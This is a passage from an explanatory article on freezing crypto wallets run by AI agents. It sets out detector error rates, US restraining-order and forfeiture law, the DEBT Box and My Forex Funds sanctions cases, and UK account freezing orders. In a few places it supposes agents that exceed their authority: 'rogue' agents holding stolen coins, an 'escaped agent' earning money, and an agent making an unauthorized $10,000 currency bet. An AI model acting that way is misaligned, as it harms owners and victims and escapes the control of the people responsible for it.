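Police seizures have since provided some of the missing data. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared Chainalysis's attributions with records from three criminal services that police had seized: BestMixer, Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. Accuracy ranged from 24.54% to 94.85%, depending on the service and the method of measurement. False positives were below 0.5%. The software missed many addresses but rarely flagged the wrong one, which is better for innocent owners than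 the reverse. *Ghost Clusters* also found that coverage changed over time, and that adding a second company's data made the results hard to generalize.

These results may not carry over to agent wallets. The study covered large services with many addresses, and an agent may have only one. On Ethereum and networks built on it, such as Base, an ordinary transfer comes from a single address, so the co-spending method that both sides trusted in *Sterlingov* does not work there.

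Where co-spending does work, one mistake can affect many people. *Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain* (2025) applied two grouping methods to Cardano, another cryptocurrency network. Together, they produced 8.8 million groups of addresses, compared with more than 18 million for either method alone. Some groups were enormous, probably because the methods wrongly joined addresses with different owners. If a freeze covers a whole group, a single false link can extend it to every address on the other side of that link.

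### What happened when the IRS relied on patterns

The best evidence on freezes triggered by transaction patterns comes from cash deposits. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Splitting up deposits to avoid the report, known as "structuring", is a crime even if the money was earned legally. The government must show that the depositor knew about the reporting rule and intended to evade it. But a shop may make the same deposits innocently, because its insurance covers only $10,000 of cash on the premises.

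The Internal Revenue Service used civil forfeiture to seize $130.6 million in 649 structuring investigations in fiscal years 2012 to 2015. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a review of a sample by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, found that the money was legal in 91% of the 278 investigations where auditors could determine its source. The owners included jewelers, restaurants and gas stations. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2017), 83% of these investigations involved legal money and no tax violation, 7.5% involved legal money and a tax violation, and 9.4% involved illegal activity or illegal money.

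In the 231 cases involving legal money and no tax violation, the government permanently took $17.1 million. Agents mostly relied on deposit patterns to establish probable cause and interviewed owners only after the seizure. In 54 investigations the owner gave a realistic explanation, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that the agents had considered it. The Justice Department had encouraged "quick hits," cases in which agents could seize property and settle faster than in a drug or money-laundering investigation.

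The 91% figure is not strictly an error rate, because some of these owners probably did break the structuring law. The head of IRS Criminal Investigation replied that the law does not distinguish between legal and illegal money, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. But the IRS's own manual described the purpose of its forfeiture program as disrupting criminal enterprises, and about nine in ten of the sampled cases did not serve that purpose.

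In October 2014, the IRS stopped pursuing structuring cases over money from legal sources unless there were exceptional circumstances. Investigations with civil seizures dropped from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 the next year, although the number had already been falling. In 2016, the IRS began inviting about 1,800 owners to ask for their money back. Money Laundering News (2017) covered a bill to write limits on these seizures into law, and Congress enacted them in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS can now seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding another crime. The agency must try to notify owners within 30 days, and an owner who asks for a hearing should get one within another 30 days.

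An agent with a spending cap could easily set off a similar rule. If its owner limits it to $500 per transfer, it may pay a $5,000 bill in ten installments of $500. The cap is a safety measure, but the installments would look like evasion to software that flags transfers just below a threshold.

### One hundred rogue wallets among 100,000

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly wrongful freezes if its targets are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 agent wallets are rogue, meaning that the agent holds stolen money. A detector that catches 95% of the rogue wallets and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 95 rogue wallets and 999 innocent ones, so only about 9% of the freezes are correct. If each wrongful freeze costs the owner $3,000, the innocent owners lose about $3 million in total.

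| False-alarm rate | Innocent wallets frozen | Rogue wallets frozen | Share of freezes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 95 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 95 | 90% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, nine in ten freezes are right if there are 100 rogue wallets. If there were only 10, slightly more than half of the freezes would be wrong at the same rate.

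A judge should therefore ask what any quoted error rate is a percentage of. "0.5% false positives" could mean that the detector flags 0.5% of innocent wallets, which here would be 500 people, or that 0.5% of flagged wallets are innocent, which would be about one person in every 200 freezes.

A 9% chance of being right would not support an injunction, and it is well below the one-in-three chance in *Pringle*. Freezing accounts on that basis would also conflict with *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that a warrant to search a bar did not allow police to search every customer without probable cause about that particular person. The law is less certain in the United Kingdom, because 9% is more than a fanciful possibility. A magistrate could arguably find reasonable grounds in each of the 1,094 cases and be wrong in 999 of them. The owner's best argument would be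 that a score provides too little information about the individual account, and that freezing ten innocent people's assets for each guilty person's is disproportionate under the Human Rights Act.

A court might compare the agent detector to a drug-sniffing dog. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a dog's alert can establish probable cause if the dog has performed well in controlled tests and the defendant can challenge the evidence. The equivalent for the detector would be a test on wallets whose controllers and activities the testers already know. Without such a test, the government has no comparable basis for relying on an alert alone.

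A second, independent piece of evidence can make wrongful freezes much rarer. Suppose investigators check whether coins from a reported theft reached any of the 1,094 flagged wallets. If the coins reached 80% of the rogue wallets and 1% of the innocent ones, 76 rogue and 10 innocent wallets would remain, and 88% of the freezes would be right. However, 19 rogue wallets that the detector had caught would escape being frozen. The improvement would be smaller if both checks tended to make mistakes about the same people, such as traders who run bots and often receive coins from strangers.

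Investigators can avoid much of this problem by tracing coins from a reported theft instead of scanning every wallet. Rogue wallets will be far more common among those that received the stolen coins than among agent wallets in general. The main risk of error is then that a holder accepted the coins in good faith, which the holder can explain at a hearing.

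## Obtaining a temporary restraining order from a US federal court

A government agency or theft victim can ask a federal district court for a TRO on the day it files its lawsuit. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in the U.S. Code (2010), sets out the steps, which are mostly the same for public and private applicants. Rule 65 provides only the procedure, so the court's power to freeze money has to come from the applicant's type of claim or from a statute.

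### The steps in Rule 65

To get an order without notice, the applicant needs a sworn statement, or a complaint verified under oath, with specific facts that clearly show that "immediate and irreparable injury" will occur before the other side can respond. Losing money is not normally irreparable, because a court can order repayment later. An applicant for a freeze therefore has to show that the other side will probably have nothing left to repay it with. The applicant has to support this with specific facts, such as "the holder has moved the coins through nine addresses since Monday", and not just the conclusion that "the funds are at risk".

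The applicant's lawyer must also certify in writing any efforts to notify the other side and why the court should not require notice. The certification will be hard to write if the owner is known and the wallet company could disconnect the agent before anyone calls the owner.

If the judge grants the order, it must give the date and hour of issue, describe the injury, and explain why the injury is irreparable and why the owner received no notice. It must also describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without referring the reader to the complaint. For crypto, that means listing the addresses and the maximum amount to be frozen. The order should also specify whether the holder may swap one token for another inside the wallet, since a swap could protect the owner from a falling price without moving the value out of reach.

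A temporary restraining order lasts for 14 days at most. The judge can extend it for good cause by up to 14 more days, and most courts read the rule as allowing only one such extension. Anything longer needs the owner's consent. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), the Supreme Court held that an order continued beyond the limit counts as a preliminary injunction and has to meet the standard for one.

The court must hold the injunction hearing at the earliest possible time, ahead of almost everything else on its calendar. If the applicant does not press its case at that hearing, the judge must dissolve the order. The owner can ask the judge to dissolve it sooner, on two days' notice to the applicant or less if the court allows. After the notice period, the judge must decide "as promptly as justice requires", which can take weeks.

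A private applicant has to give security, usually a bond, to cover the owner's losses if the freeze was wrongful. The United States and its agencies are exempt. The Supreme Court explained in *W. R. Grace & Co. v. Local Union 759* (1983) that someone harmed by a mistaken injunction cannot claim damages for it without a bond. So an owner whose money the government froze by honest mistake will get the money back, but probably nothing for a missed payroll or a lost customer.

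An order binds the parties, their officers, employees, agents and lawyers, and anyone acting in concert with them, once they have actual notice of it. "Agents" means people and companies, not software. A court cannot fine or jail a program for contempt, so the order has to reach someone who can stop the transfers, such as the owner, the company running the model or the company holding the wallet's key. A wallet company might argue that it is not acting in concert with anyone. The applicant can avoid that dispute by naming the company as a nominal or "relief" defendant, a party that holds the money but that the applicant doesn't accuse of wrongdoing. If the applicant can't find anyone who controls the wallet or its key, a TRO will not by itself stop the transfers.

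### *Grupo Mexicano* and the need for a legal basis

A creditor can meet every requirement in Rule 65 and still have no right to a freeze. Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo, a Mexican holding company, issued $250 million of unsecured notes, and a group of investment funds bought about $75 million of them, according to LexPlug's *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo v. Alliance Bond Fund*. The company ran into trouble with a toll road program and missed an interest payment. The funds sued for the debt and persuaded a federal judge in New York to stop the company from transferring its most valuable remaining asset to other creditors.

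In *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the trial judge had no power to freeze a debtor's property for a creditor who had not yet won a judgment. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that federal courts have the equitable powers that the English Court of Chancery had in 1789, and Chancery did not issue such freezes. English courts began issuing them only in 1975. The worldwide order that Binance obtained in Abu Dhabi derives from that English practice, and the availability of such orders is one reason a theft victim might prefer to sue there.

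Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, pointed out that debtors could now send assets abroad almost instantly and argued that equity should adapt. The federal government also supported the creditors, in a brief by Waxman, Ogden and colleagues. Scalia answered that Congress should decide whether to give creditors such a powerful weapon. Faster payments have since strengthened Ginsburg's argument, but the ruling still stands.

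*Grupo Mexicano* does not cover equitable claims, in which the applicant asks for particular property or for the return of wrongful gains. In *Deckert v. Independence Shares Corp.* (1940), the Court had allowed an order protecting funds that defrauded investors wanted back, and *Grupo Mexicano* left that decision in place. A victim who claims ownership of specific coins can therefore ask for a freeze, while one who claims only to be owed money generally can't. If a wallet holds $500,000 and tracing connects $300,000 of it to a theft, the victim has a good basis for freezing the $300,000 and a poor one for freezing the rest.

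The user whose agent lost $10,000 on an unauthorized currency bet would probably have only a claim for damages against whoever supplied the agent, so *Grupo Mexicano* would rule out a freeze under the court's general powers. Rule 64 lets federal courts use state remedies such as attachment, so the user could still seek one if the state's conditions were met.

### Statutes that authorize a freeze

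Congress has given the government several powers that do not depend on 18th-century equity. The civil forfeiture statute, 18 U.S.C. 983(j), is probably the best fit for a wallet with no identifiable owner, because the government brings a civil forfeiture case against the property itself. Before filing that case, the government can get a restraining order without notice by showing probable cause that the property is subject to forfeiture and that notice would jeopardize its availability. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the court extends it for good cause or the owner consents to a longer period. Anyone who asks for a hearing must get one before the order expires. To keep the property frozen longer without filing a forfeiture complaint, the government must give notice and show a "substantial probability" of winning, and the judge must weigh the hardship to the owner. This second order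 lasts up to 90 days, though the court can extend it.

The criminal version, 21 U.S.C. 853(e), works in much the same way. Congress wrote it for drug cases, and other statutes extend it to many crimes, including wire fraud. It applies to property that a defendant would forfeit on conviction, so prosecutors need a person or company they expect to charge.

Under 18 U.S.C. 1345, the Attorney General can sue to stop someone who is committing fraud or is about to. Its clause on freezing property covers only banking crimes and health care offenses. A broader clause lets the court act to prevent "continuing and substantial injury", but courts disagree on how far it lets them freeze money in other fraud cases.

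| Legal basis | What the applicant must show to act without notice | AI-controlled funds it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Equitable claim, using Rule 65 | A likely right to these coins, and specific facts showing that they will otherwise be lost | Coins traced to a victim, even if no person intended the theft |
| 18 U.S.C. 983(j) | Probable cause for civil forfeiture, and a risk that notice would put the coins out of reach | A wallet with no known owner, if the coins are connected to a crime |
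| 21 U.S.C. 853(e) | Probable cause that a conviction would lead to forfeiture, and the same risk | The wallet of a suspect who used an agent to steal |
| 18 U.S.C. 1345 | A person committing fraud or about to, and Rule 65's conditions | Money from a fraud that a person is running through an agent |

The equitable claim is the safest choice if nobody knows whether a person was behind the theft, because the other three depend on a crime. None of the four would cover money an escaped agent earned legitimately. Regulators also have their own statutes for the markets they supervise, and the two best-documented recent failures began with regulators' applications.

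### DEBT Box and the 33 closed accounts

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued DEBT Box, a crypto business in Utah, on July 26, 2023. The SEC alleged a nearly $50 million fraud involving "node licenses", which were supposed to earn buyers new crypto tokens, and froze what Fortune (2023) described as millions of dollars. Judge Robert Shelby's sanctions order, *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Digital Licensing et al* (Shelby, 2024), describes in detail how the SEC got the freeze.

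Shelby heard only from the SEC on July 28. The agency had argued that it needed to show only that it would probably win and that the wrong was reasonably likely to be repeated. Shelby replied that his appeals court did not allow a relaxed test, and that he was ready to deny the application because the SEC had not addressed irreparable harm. After a recess, the SEC's lead lawyer said that the defendants had closed around 33 bank accounts in the previous 48 hours, but that he did not have the number in front of him. Shelby granted the TRO and put a receiver in charge of DEBT Box. He later called the 33 accounts the most important evidence of irreparable harm.

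In fact, no accounts had closed in those 48 hours, or at any point in July. Over several years, 24 had closed. Banks had closed at least 12 of them, and there was no evidence that the defendants had closed the others. The SEC had also cited a defendant's June account closures and the removal of $720,000 as an example of money moving overseas. The bank had closed those accounts too, and the money had gone to a credit union in Sandy, Utah. The SEC's own accountant had filed records showing this. The last overseas transfer the agency knew about was from December 2022.

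Another SEC attorney at the hearing knew at once that the statement was wrong. By her account, she had told the lead lawyer that staff had *learned* of closures in the past two days. She did not correct him because she had little courtroom experience and worried about interrupting, and afterwards she didn't think the error was material.

The error came out in September, when the defendants asked Shelby to dissolve the freeze and pointed to the accountant's data. The SEC responded that two accounts had been "substantially drained of assets" shortly before the hearing, and said this was consistent with what it had told the court. Shelby considered that response perhaps the clearest sign of bad faith in the case. He dissolved the freeze on October 6, after 70 days and six successive orders. In each of the first four orders, he had stated that he intended to renew the freeze unless someone objected,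 and nobody objected until day 46.

The SEC admitted that its lawyers had presented inferences as facts but denied intending to mislead anyone. Shelby rejected that explanation on March 18, 2024, and ordered the agency to pay the legal fees and costs arising from the TRO, as well as the receiver's fees and costs. On May 28, he dismissed the case and set the amount at about $1.8 million, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *After 'gross misuse of power,' prosecutors must pay $1.8M* (2024). The SEC can sue again only in the same court and before Shelby, under the dismissal order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah (2024). It does not appear to have done so. The agency also closed its Salt Lake office for budget and efficiency reasons, according to CoinDesk's *SEC to Shutter Office Behind Failed DEBT Box Crypto Lawsuit* (2024).

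None of this established that DEBT Box was an honest business. Shelby had found at the first hearing that the SEC was likely to win on the merits, and he stressed in the sanctions order that he had not evaluated them further. One group of defendants had asked for its business losses, but the sanction covered only fees and costs. To recover those, an owner needs records that tie the work to the TRO. In his fee ruling, *Memorandum Decision and Order* (Shelby, 2024), Shelby awarded nothing to a defendant who had asked for at least $29,788, because the invoices did not show which work concerned the TRO.

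### My Forex Funds and the tax payment

On August 28, 2023, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sued Traders Global Group, which ran a trading business called My Forex Funds, and its owner, Murtuza Kazmi. The next day, a federal judge in New Jersey froze all of the defendants' assets without notice and appointed a receiver with power to suspend the business. The CFTC used its own statute, 7 U.S.C. 13a-1, which allows such orders.

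The agency's investigator had sworn that C$31.5 million, 97% of the money leaving a company account in the period he examined, went to an "unidentified Kazmi account". In fact, the company had paid it to the Canada Revenue Agency, C$27 million for corporate tax due and C$4.5 million toward the next year's tax.

The CFTC already knew this, according to *Report and Recommendation of the Special Master* (Linares, 2025), by a retired judge the court had appointed to investigate. In June 2023, the CFTC's investigator wrote of the money, "I don't know where it goes," but by July 7 his draft declaration described it as a transfer to Kazmi. On August 17, 11 days before the lawsuit, the Ontario Securities Commission told the investigator and the CFTC's lead attorney by email that both payments were tax. The investigator replied. The attorney filed the email in a folder and later testified that he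 did not remember reading it.

On September 22, the CFTC relied on the transfers again to oppose loosening the freeze. Four days later, Kazmi's lawyers raised the error, noting that the bank codes on the payments, "TXINS" and "TXBAL", were standard for Canadian tax. The investigator asked whether he should correct his declaration, and the attorney told him he need not because the defendants had already informed the court. On October 31, the agency did correct another investigator's declaration, which had named the wrong website.

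At the injunction hearing on November 6, ten weeks after the freeze began, the investigator testified that he had learned about the tax payments after filing. This was also false. On November 14, Judge Zahid Quraishi cut the freeze to $12.08 million and removed the receiver. He found "scant particularized evidence" that the defendants meant to dissipate assets, but enough initial evidence of fraud to restrict the business. Two days later, the attorney found the August email and drafted a letter to the judge, but his superiors chose instead to disclose the email in a footnote to a brief about the receiver's fees.

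The CFTC argued that the error was immaterial, since spending defrauded customers' money on taxes is no better than sending it to the owner. That might be a fair point about the fraud claim, but it doesn't help justify an emergency freeze, because a company that has just paid C$31.5 million in taxes to its own government does not appear to be hiding its money. Linares concluded that the agency had acted willfully and in bad faith, and that the false statement had probably affected the decision to impose the freeze, or at least to keep it.

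The CFTC did not object to his report. Judge Edward Kiel's *Order* (Kiel, 2025) adopted it on May 13, 2025, and dismissed the case with prejudice, so the agency cannot bring the same claims again. The court later ordered the agency to pay $3.1 million in legal fees, according to Reuters' *CFTC ordered to pay $3.1 million legal tab* (2025). In April 2026, My Forex Funds began emailing traders about money it had owed them since the shutdown, according to *What Happened to My Forex Funds* on the trading website FundedTrading. The CFTC therefore also lost, because of its own conduct, a case in which a judge had seen initial evidence of fraud, and no court will now decide whether those customers were cheated.

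### Checks when nobody speaks for the other side

Shelby was not careless. He caught the SEC's legal error, nearly refused the order and stopped to think about it. He then relied on an unsworn remark from a lawyer who was unsure of the number. An oath would not have been enough on its own, because the false statement in New Jersey was sworn. The following checks would probably have caught one error or the other:

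- **Put new facts under oath.** If a lawyer brings back news from a recess, the person who knows the facts should testify before the judge relies on them.
- **Ask who did it and when.** A bank closing a customer's account is not evidence that the customer is fleeing, and a transfer from last December says little about this week.
- **Trace each important payment to a named recipient.** If the applicant doesn't know who received the money, the affidavit should say so and describe what investigators did to find out.
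- **Look for an ordinary explanation.** Taxes, wages and suppliers account for many large payments.
- **Search the file on the day of the application.** The search should cover messages from other agencies and every figure that the argument for a freeze depends on.
- **Label inferences.** The SEC could have told Shelby that it suspected money was going overseas and listed its reasons, which he could then have tested.
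- **Ask the rest of the team.** Before signing, the judge can ask everyone present for the applicant whether anything they have heard is wrong or incomplete.

The duty to be accurate continues after the judge signs the order. An applicant that finds a mistake should correct it immediately in a separate filing, even if the other side has already pointed it out. American lawyers have a duty in ex parte hearings much like the English duty of full and frank disclosure. Professional conduct rules in Utah and New Jersey require them to reveal material facts that hurt their own case.

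The My Forex Funds mistake is easier to repeat with an agent's wallet, because an agent may pay dozens of unlabeled addresses a day for data, computing power and other services. An affidavit might describe a $31,500 payment as a transfer to "another wallet under the agent's control" when the agent was paying a cloud computing company's bill. Before using a payment as evidence of flight, investigators should check whether similar amounts went to the same address in earlier months. They should also ask the wallet company or the owner's service providers about the payment if they can do so without warning the owner.

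The judge should also be wary of renewing a freeze just because nobody has objected. Defendants whose assets are frozen may be silent because they can't pay a lawyer, though courts can release some of the money for that purpose. In the DEBT Box case, one group of defendants reported 415.6 hours of legal work on the TRO and receivership, and asked for $252,315.50. An owner with $40,000 in a frozen account could not pay for that much work, so similar errors in smaller cases may never come to light. Courts could give those owners some protection by setting a hearing date in the first order and requiring the government to prove its case again on that date, even if the owner does not appear.

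## Obtaining an account freezing order in the United Kingdom

An account freezing order (AFO) blocks withdrawals from a UK account for up to two years, and the authorities do not have to charge anyone with a crime to obtain one. The rules are in Chapter 3B of Part 5 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002. Magistrates' courts in England and Wales, and sheriffs in Scotland, have been able to make AFOs since January 2018, and magistrates' courts in Northern Ireland since June 2021.

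### Who can apply, and what the order does

Police constables, accredited financial investigators, and officers of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC, the tax authority) or the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) can apply for an account freezing order. A senior officer must make or authorize the application, which in the police means an inspector or above. The account can be with a bank, a building society, or an electronic money or payment institution such as Revolut. The suspected money must total at least £1,000. A theft victim can't apply and must either persuade one of these agencies to do so or go to the High Court.

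The court may make the order if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the money is "recoverable property", which broadly means the proceeds of crime, or that any person intends to use it in unlawful conduct. The officer may apply without notice only if warning the owner would prejudice later steps to forfeit the money. The Act does not require sworn, specific facts about immediate harm, as Rule 65 does in the United States.

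The order must provide for notice to the people it affects. In a 2024 case brought by Michael Harvey, the High Court held that the magistrates' court must serve a copy on the account holder and the financial institution, according to New Law Journal's *Law digests* (2024).

The court can exclude some money from the freeze, at the start or later, so that the owner can pay living expenses, run a business or hire a lawyer. An exclusion for legal costs must be reasonable and state a total. Magistrates must consider that it is desirable for the owner to have a lawyer, and must ignore the possibility of legal aid. A sheriff cannot release money for the legal costs of these proceedings.

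An officer or anyone affected by the order can ask the court at any time to vary it or set it aside. If the court made the order without notice, it must consider the matter afresh instead of reviewing its earlier decision, according to Laidlaw and Scott (2026), a barrister and a solicitor who write about defending these cases.

### From freeze to forfeiture

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the state can forfeit frozen money without a judge deciding where it came from. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act, a senior officer can send a forfeiture notice if satisfied that the money is recoverable or that someone intends to use it for crime. The notice gives at least 30 days to object, and if nobody does, the money goes to the state. Anyone may object in writing, including people who never received the notice, and the Act does not require them to give reasons.

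An objection cancels the notice, and the freeze ends 48 hours later unless the authorities apply to extend it or ask a court for forfeiture. Weekends and public holidays do not count, so if an objection arrives at 4 p.m. on a Thursday, the authorities normally have until 4 p.m. on Monday. An owner who misses the deadline for objecting has another 30 days to ask a court to undo the forfeiture, or longer in exceptional circumstances.

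If a forfeiture case goes to court, the authorities must show that the money is more likely than not to be recoverable property or intended for crime. Either side can appeal the decision within 30 days. Applying for forfeiture keeps the account frozen until the court has dealt with the application, even if that takes more than two years from the start of the freeze. An account frozen in March 2024 could still be frozen in 2027 if the police applied for forfeiture in February 2026.

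People other than the account holder may claim the money under Part 5 of the Act. A victim can recover it by showing that it belongs to them, that unlawful conduct deprived them of it, and that it was not already the proceeds of crime. Any other owner has to wait until the grounds for the freeze no longer exist or the court has refused forfeiture, and the account holder can block that release by objecting. No money can be released under these rules while forfeiture proceedings over it are pending.

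An account holder who loses money because of the freeze can get compensation only if the circumstances are "exceptional" and the state forfeits none of the money. If a court forfeits £1,000 of a £100,000 balance, the owner cannot claim under this provision for losses caused by freezing the other £99,000.

### Full and frank disclosure, and *Mileage Reclaim*

Public authorities, like private parties, must tell the court what the absent side would have said. The applicant must make proper inquiries first, so not knowing about a problem is no excuse if a reasonable check would have revealed it. An officer does not meet the duty of disclosure merely by stating that they know about it and have complied.

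These principles come from the summary of the law in *Mileage Reclaim Limited v North Somerset Magistrates' Court* (Linden, 2024), a case in which HMRC eventually admitted breaking most of them. Mileage Reclaim, which traded as Taxbuddi and had 89 employees, claimed tax rebates for people with work expenses and kept 30% of the money. HMRC suspected it of falsely presenting employees as self-employed to obtain more than £1.7 million in rebates.

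On February 22, 2024, an HMRC officer, Mark Humphreys, applied to freeze the company's accounts with Revolut and Wise. His nine-page statement had no documents attached. He wrongly told the court that employees taxed through their employer's payroll could not claim travel expenses back from HMRC, so any such claim was either a mistake or a fraud. The law allows these claims if the employer has not paid the expenses, and HMRC publishes guidance on making them. Humphreys also ticked "No" on the application form in answer to whether he knew of anything that might undermine his case.

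The hearing was apparently remote and lasted perhaps five minutes. The court asked why the company had not received notice, and Humphreys said that its owner lived in Dubai and might move the money. The court does not seem to have asked about the alleged fraud or what a freeze would do to the business. It gave no reasons for the order. The Revolut account held all of the company's working capital, as well as money belonging to 318 clients.

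On March 3 the company applied to set the order aside, and Humphreys admitted his error four days later. HMRC argued that it still had grounds for suspicion, and it refused or did not answer requests to release money for clients and business expenses. On March 21 the case came before three magistrates in Taunton, who had other cases to hear that day and no time scheduled to read the papers. The next available date there seemed to be in August or September. After the company's solicitors looked elsewhere, a court in London offered June 27, 116 days after the application.

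In May, the company asked the High Court for judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully. HMRC defended the fairness of the original hearing until 2 p.m. on the day of the High Court hearing, when its barrister conceded that it had been unfair and called the February application "woefully inadequate". He accepted that the application had not contained enough evidence to justify a freeze, that the officer had not made adequate inquiries, and that the magistrates' court should have asked about the merits and given reasons.

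Linden nevertheless refused permission for the judicial review. He reasoned that Parliament had given owners a remedy in the magistrates' court, which could hear evidence, take HMRC's conduct into account and adjust the order. If he quashed the order, the company would pay most of the money out to clients, staff and suppliers, and HMRC would struggle to recover it if the fraud allegation was true. He had suggested a delayed or conditional quashing order, but both sides thought only an immediate one would help the company. He also doubted that ending the freeze three weeks sooner would make much difference, because most of the damage had already happened.

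That last reason is hard on owners, because the longer a court keeps them waiting, the less they can gain from asking the High Court to intervene. The worry about the money being paid out is more persuasive, though it applies to almost every freeze. The outcome of the June 27 hearing does not appear to have been published.

### Challenges that succeeded

The magistrates' court can set aside an AFO even if the suspicion behind it is reasonable. In *National Crime Agency v Westminster Magistrates' Court* (2022), which concerned accounts connected to the Russian businessman Petr Aven, the High Court held that a court reviewing an AFO must also consider fairness and whether the applicant misled the court that made it. An applicant who breaches the disclosure duty therefore risks losing the order, but courts are reluctant to release suspected criminal money to punish an official's mistake. In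 an earlier case on restraint orders, the Court of Appeal contemplated doing so for "appalling" failures.

The High Court will intervene if magistrates have already refused a remedy and their decision was flawed. In early 2026, it quashed a refusal to let an account holder draw living expenses because the magistrates' reasons were plainly inadequate, according to Spencer West's *High Court quashes Magistrates’ refusal to vary Account Freezing Order* (2026). Spencer West, the law firm that brought the challenge, reports that the magistrates gave no written reasons. An owner who has received a poorly reasoned refusal is therefore in a stronger position than one who, like Mileage Reclaim, is still waiting for a hearing.

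Some owners get a freeze lifted without a contested hearing. Laidlaw and Scott describe a Ukrainian man who had several hundred thousand pounds frozen in early 2024 after he made large cash deposits, sometimes more than one in a day. He had fled Kharkiv and moved his family's savings through Poland. Once his lawyers had documented where the money came from, HMRC itself asked the court to lift the freeze. The deposits probably justified suspicion at first, and only the owner could explain them.

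### The High Court freezing injunction

A private claimant, or a public body that prefers this route, can ask the High Court for a freezing injunction, the English order on which Binance's worldwide freeze was modelled. The claimant needs a good arguable case and solid evidence of a real risk that the defendant will put assets out of reach. The claimant normally applies without notice, under the same duty of full and frank disclosure.

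| | Account freezing order | High Court freezing injunction |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Police, HMRC, SFO and certain investigators | Anyone with a suitable claim |
| Evidence | Reasonable grounds to suspect | A good arguable case and a real risk that assets will disappear |
| Hearing with both sides | When someone applies to vary or end the order | On a return date set in the first order, usually within a week or two |
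| Maximum length | Two years, or longer if a forfeiture application is pending | None, but the judge must decide on the return date whether to continue |
| Payment for a wrongful freeze | Only in exceptional circumstances, and only if the state forfeits nothing | Usually a promise by the claimant to pay damages if the court orders it |

The injunction usually leaves the defendant some money to live on. In *Tripwire South LLC v Astor International Limited & Ors*, for instance, the High Court froze up to $25 million of each defendant's assets, but let the defendants continue ordinary business dealings and spend a set weekly amount on living expenses and a reasonable sum on lawyers.

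At the return date, the claimant must justify the freeze in front of the defendant. A 2025 case shows the risk of omitting that hearing. According to Zeno.FM's *English High Court considers tests for worldwide freezers*, the notes to a legal podcast, the claimant had asked only to freeze a London property but obtained a worldwide order. The order had no return date and no allowance for living or legal expenses. The defendant waited more than 18 weeks for the hearing transcript, which revealed the discrepancy, and the court lifted the order for lack of full and frank disclosure.

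The promise to pay damages, known as a cross-undertaking, gives claimants a financial reason to be careful. Courts often excuse public bodies from giving one when those bodies are enforcing the law, but not always when the state is pursuing its own money. In 2024, the Court of Appeal upheld a requirement that HMRC give an unlimited undertaking before a court appointed provisional liquidators to take control of a company, as Maitland Chambers' *Timothy Harry successful in the Court of Appeal case* reports.

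HMRC may soon have to pay under such a promise. In November 2024 it sent the company Ducas a £171 million bill for national insurance, a payroll tax, and obtained High Court freezing orders without notice. Shortly before a four-week hearing in 2026, HMRC conceded the company's appeal in full, according to JHA (2026), the law firm involved. The court will now examine what damage the freezing orders did, and any award would be based on the cross-undertakings that Ducas's lawyers kept in place, as Devereux Chambers' *Chris Stone KC and David Bedenham KC success* explains. Mileage Reclaim, by contrast, would have to prove exceptional circumstances to get any compensation, even if it cleared its name completely.

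An injunction can also last much longer than an AFO. B4's *£25m alcohol tax evasion tribunal case decided against HMRC* reports that HMRC obtained a worldwide freezing order against one businessman in July 2015, and that the order was still in place more than seven years later when he won his tax appeal. The judge described HMRC's evidence as frequently evasive and at times misleading.

### Two years on suspicion

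Critics of AFOs argue that the low threshold and long maximum duration together favor the state. Suspicion is a reasonable basis for acting quickly, when officers have had little time to investigate, but the same test still applies in the 23rd month. The American civil forfeiture statute, by contrast, requires stronger evidence for a longer freeze. British agencies can also ask the High Court for a property freezing order, but this requires a good arguable case, as CrimeLine's *DPP v Patrick Tristram Bijou* explains. Agencies therefore have an obvious reason to choose the magistrates' court, where the test is easier.

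The Home Office's *Proceeds of crime denied* (2026) counts 2,653 AFOs over £277.1 million in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in the year to March 2026, up from 2,221 over £219.8 million the year before. Orders of £1 million or more account for almost half of the money but number only 39, and the rest average about £54,000. An owner could spend much of that amount on lawyers in a case as heavily contested as Mileage Reclaim's.

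In the same year, the authorities forfeited £100.4 million from bank accounts through 1,497 orders, up from £65 million through 1,123 orders, according to *Proceeds of crime recovered* (2026). Many forfeitures follow freezes from earlier years, so dividing the forfeitures by the freezes does not give a success rate. The Home Office does not appear to publish the number of orders that courts set aside or officers abandoned, which would be the most helpful figure.

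Defenders of AFOs answer that a court makes every order and can change it at any time. Courts can also choose a period well below the maximum. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *Jonathan Lennon KC*, HMRC obtained an order lasting only four months in February 2026 over more than £400,000 held in Japanese yen, and the order was later discharged.

This answer holds only if the hearings are thorough and prompt. A five-minute hearing with no questions about the evidence is barely a judicial check, and a right to apply at any time gives little protection if the court cannot hear the application for 116 days. Edmonds Marshall McMahon's *PART 5 POCA Orders*, a law firm's commentary on *Mileage Reclaim*, points out that applications without notice are easier to fit into a court's schedule than contested ones. The state therefore tends to be heard sooner than the owner. Even owners who succeed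 can wait a long time. Spencer West reports recovering about £1 million for a client after nearly two years, with HMRC opposing throughout.

Magistrates could fix much of this without new legislation. The Act sets a maximum length for an order but no minimum, so a court could make the first order for 28 days and set a hearing date before it expires. Extending an order counts as varying it, and the court must give everyone affected an opportunity to be heard before it does so. The officer would then have to return with better evidence, even if the owner could not afford to apply.

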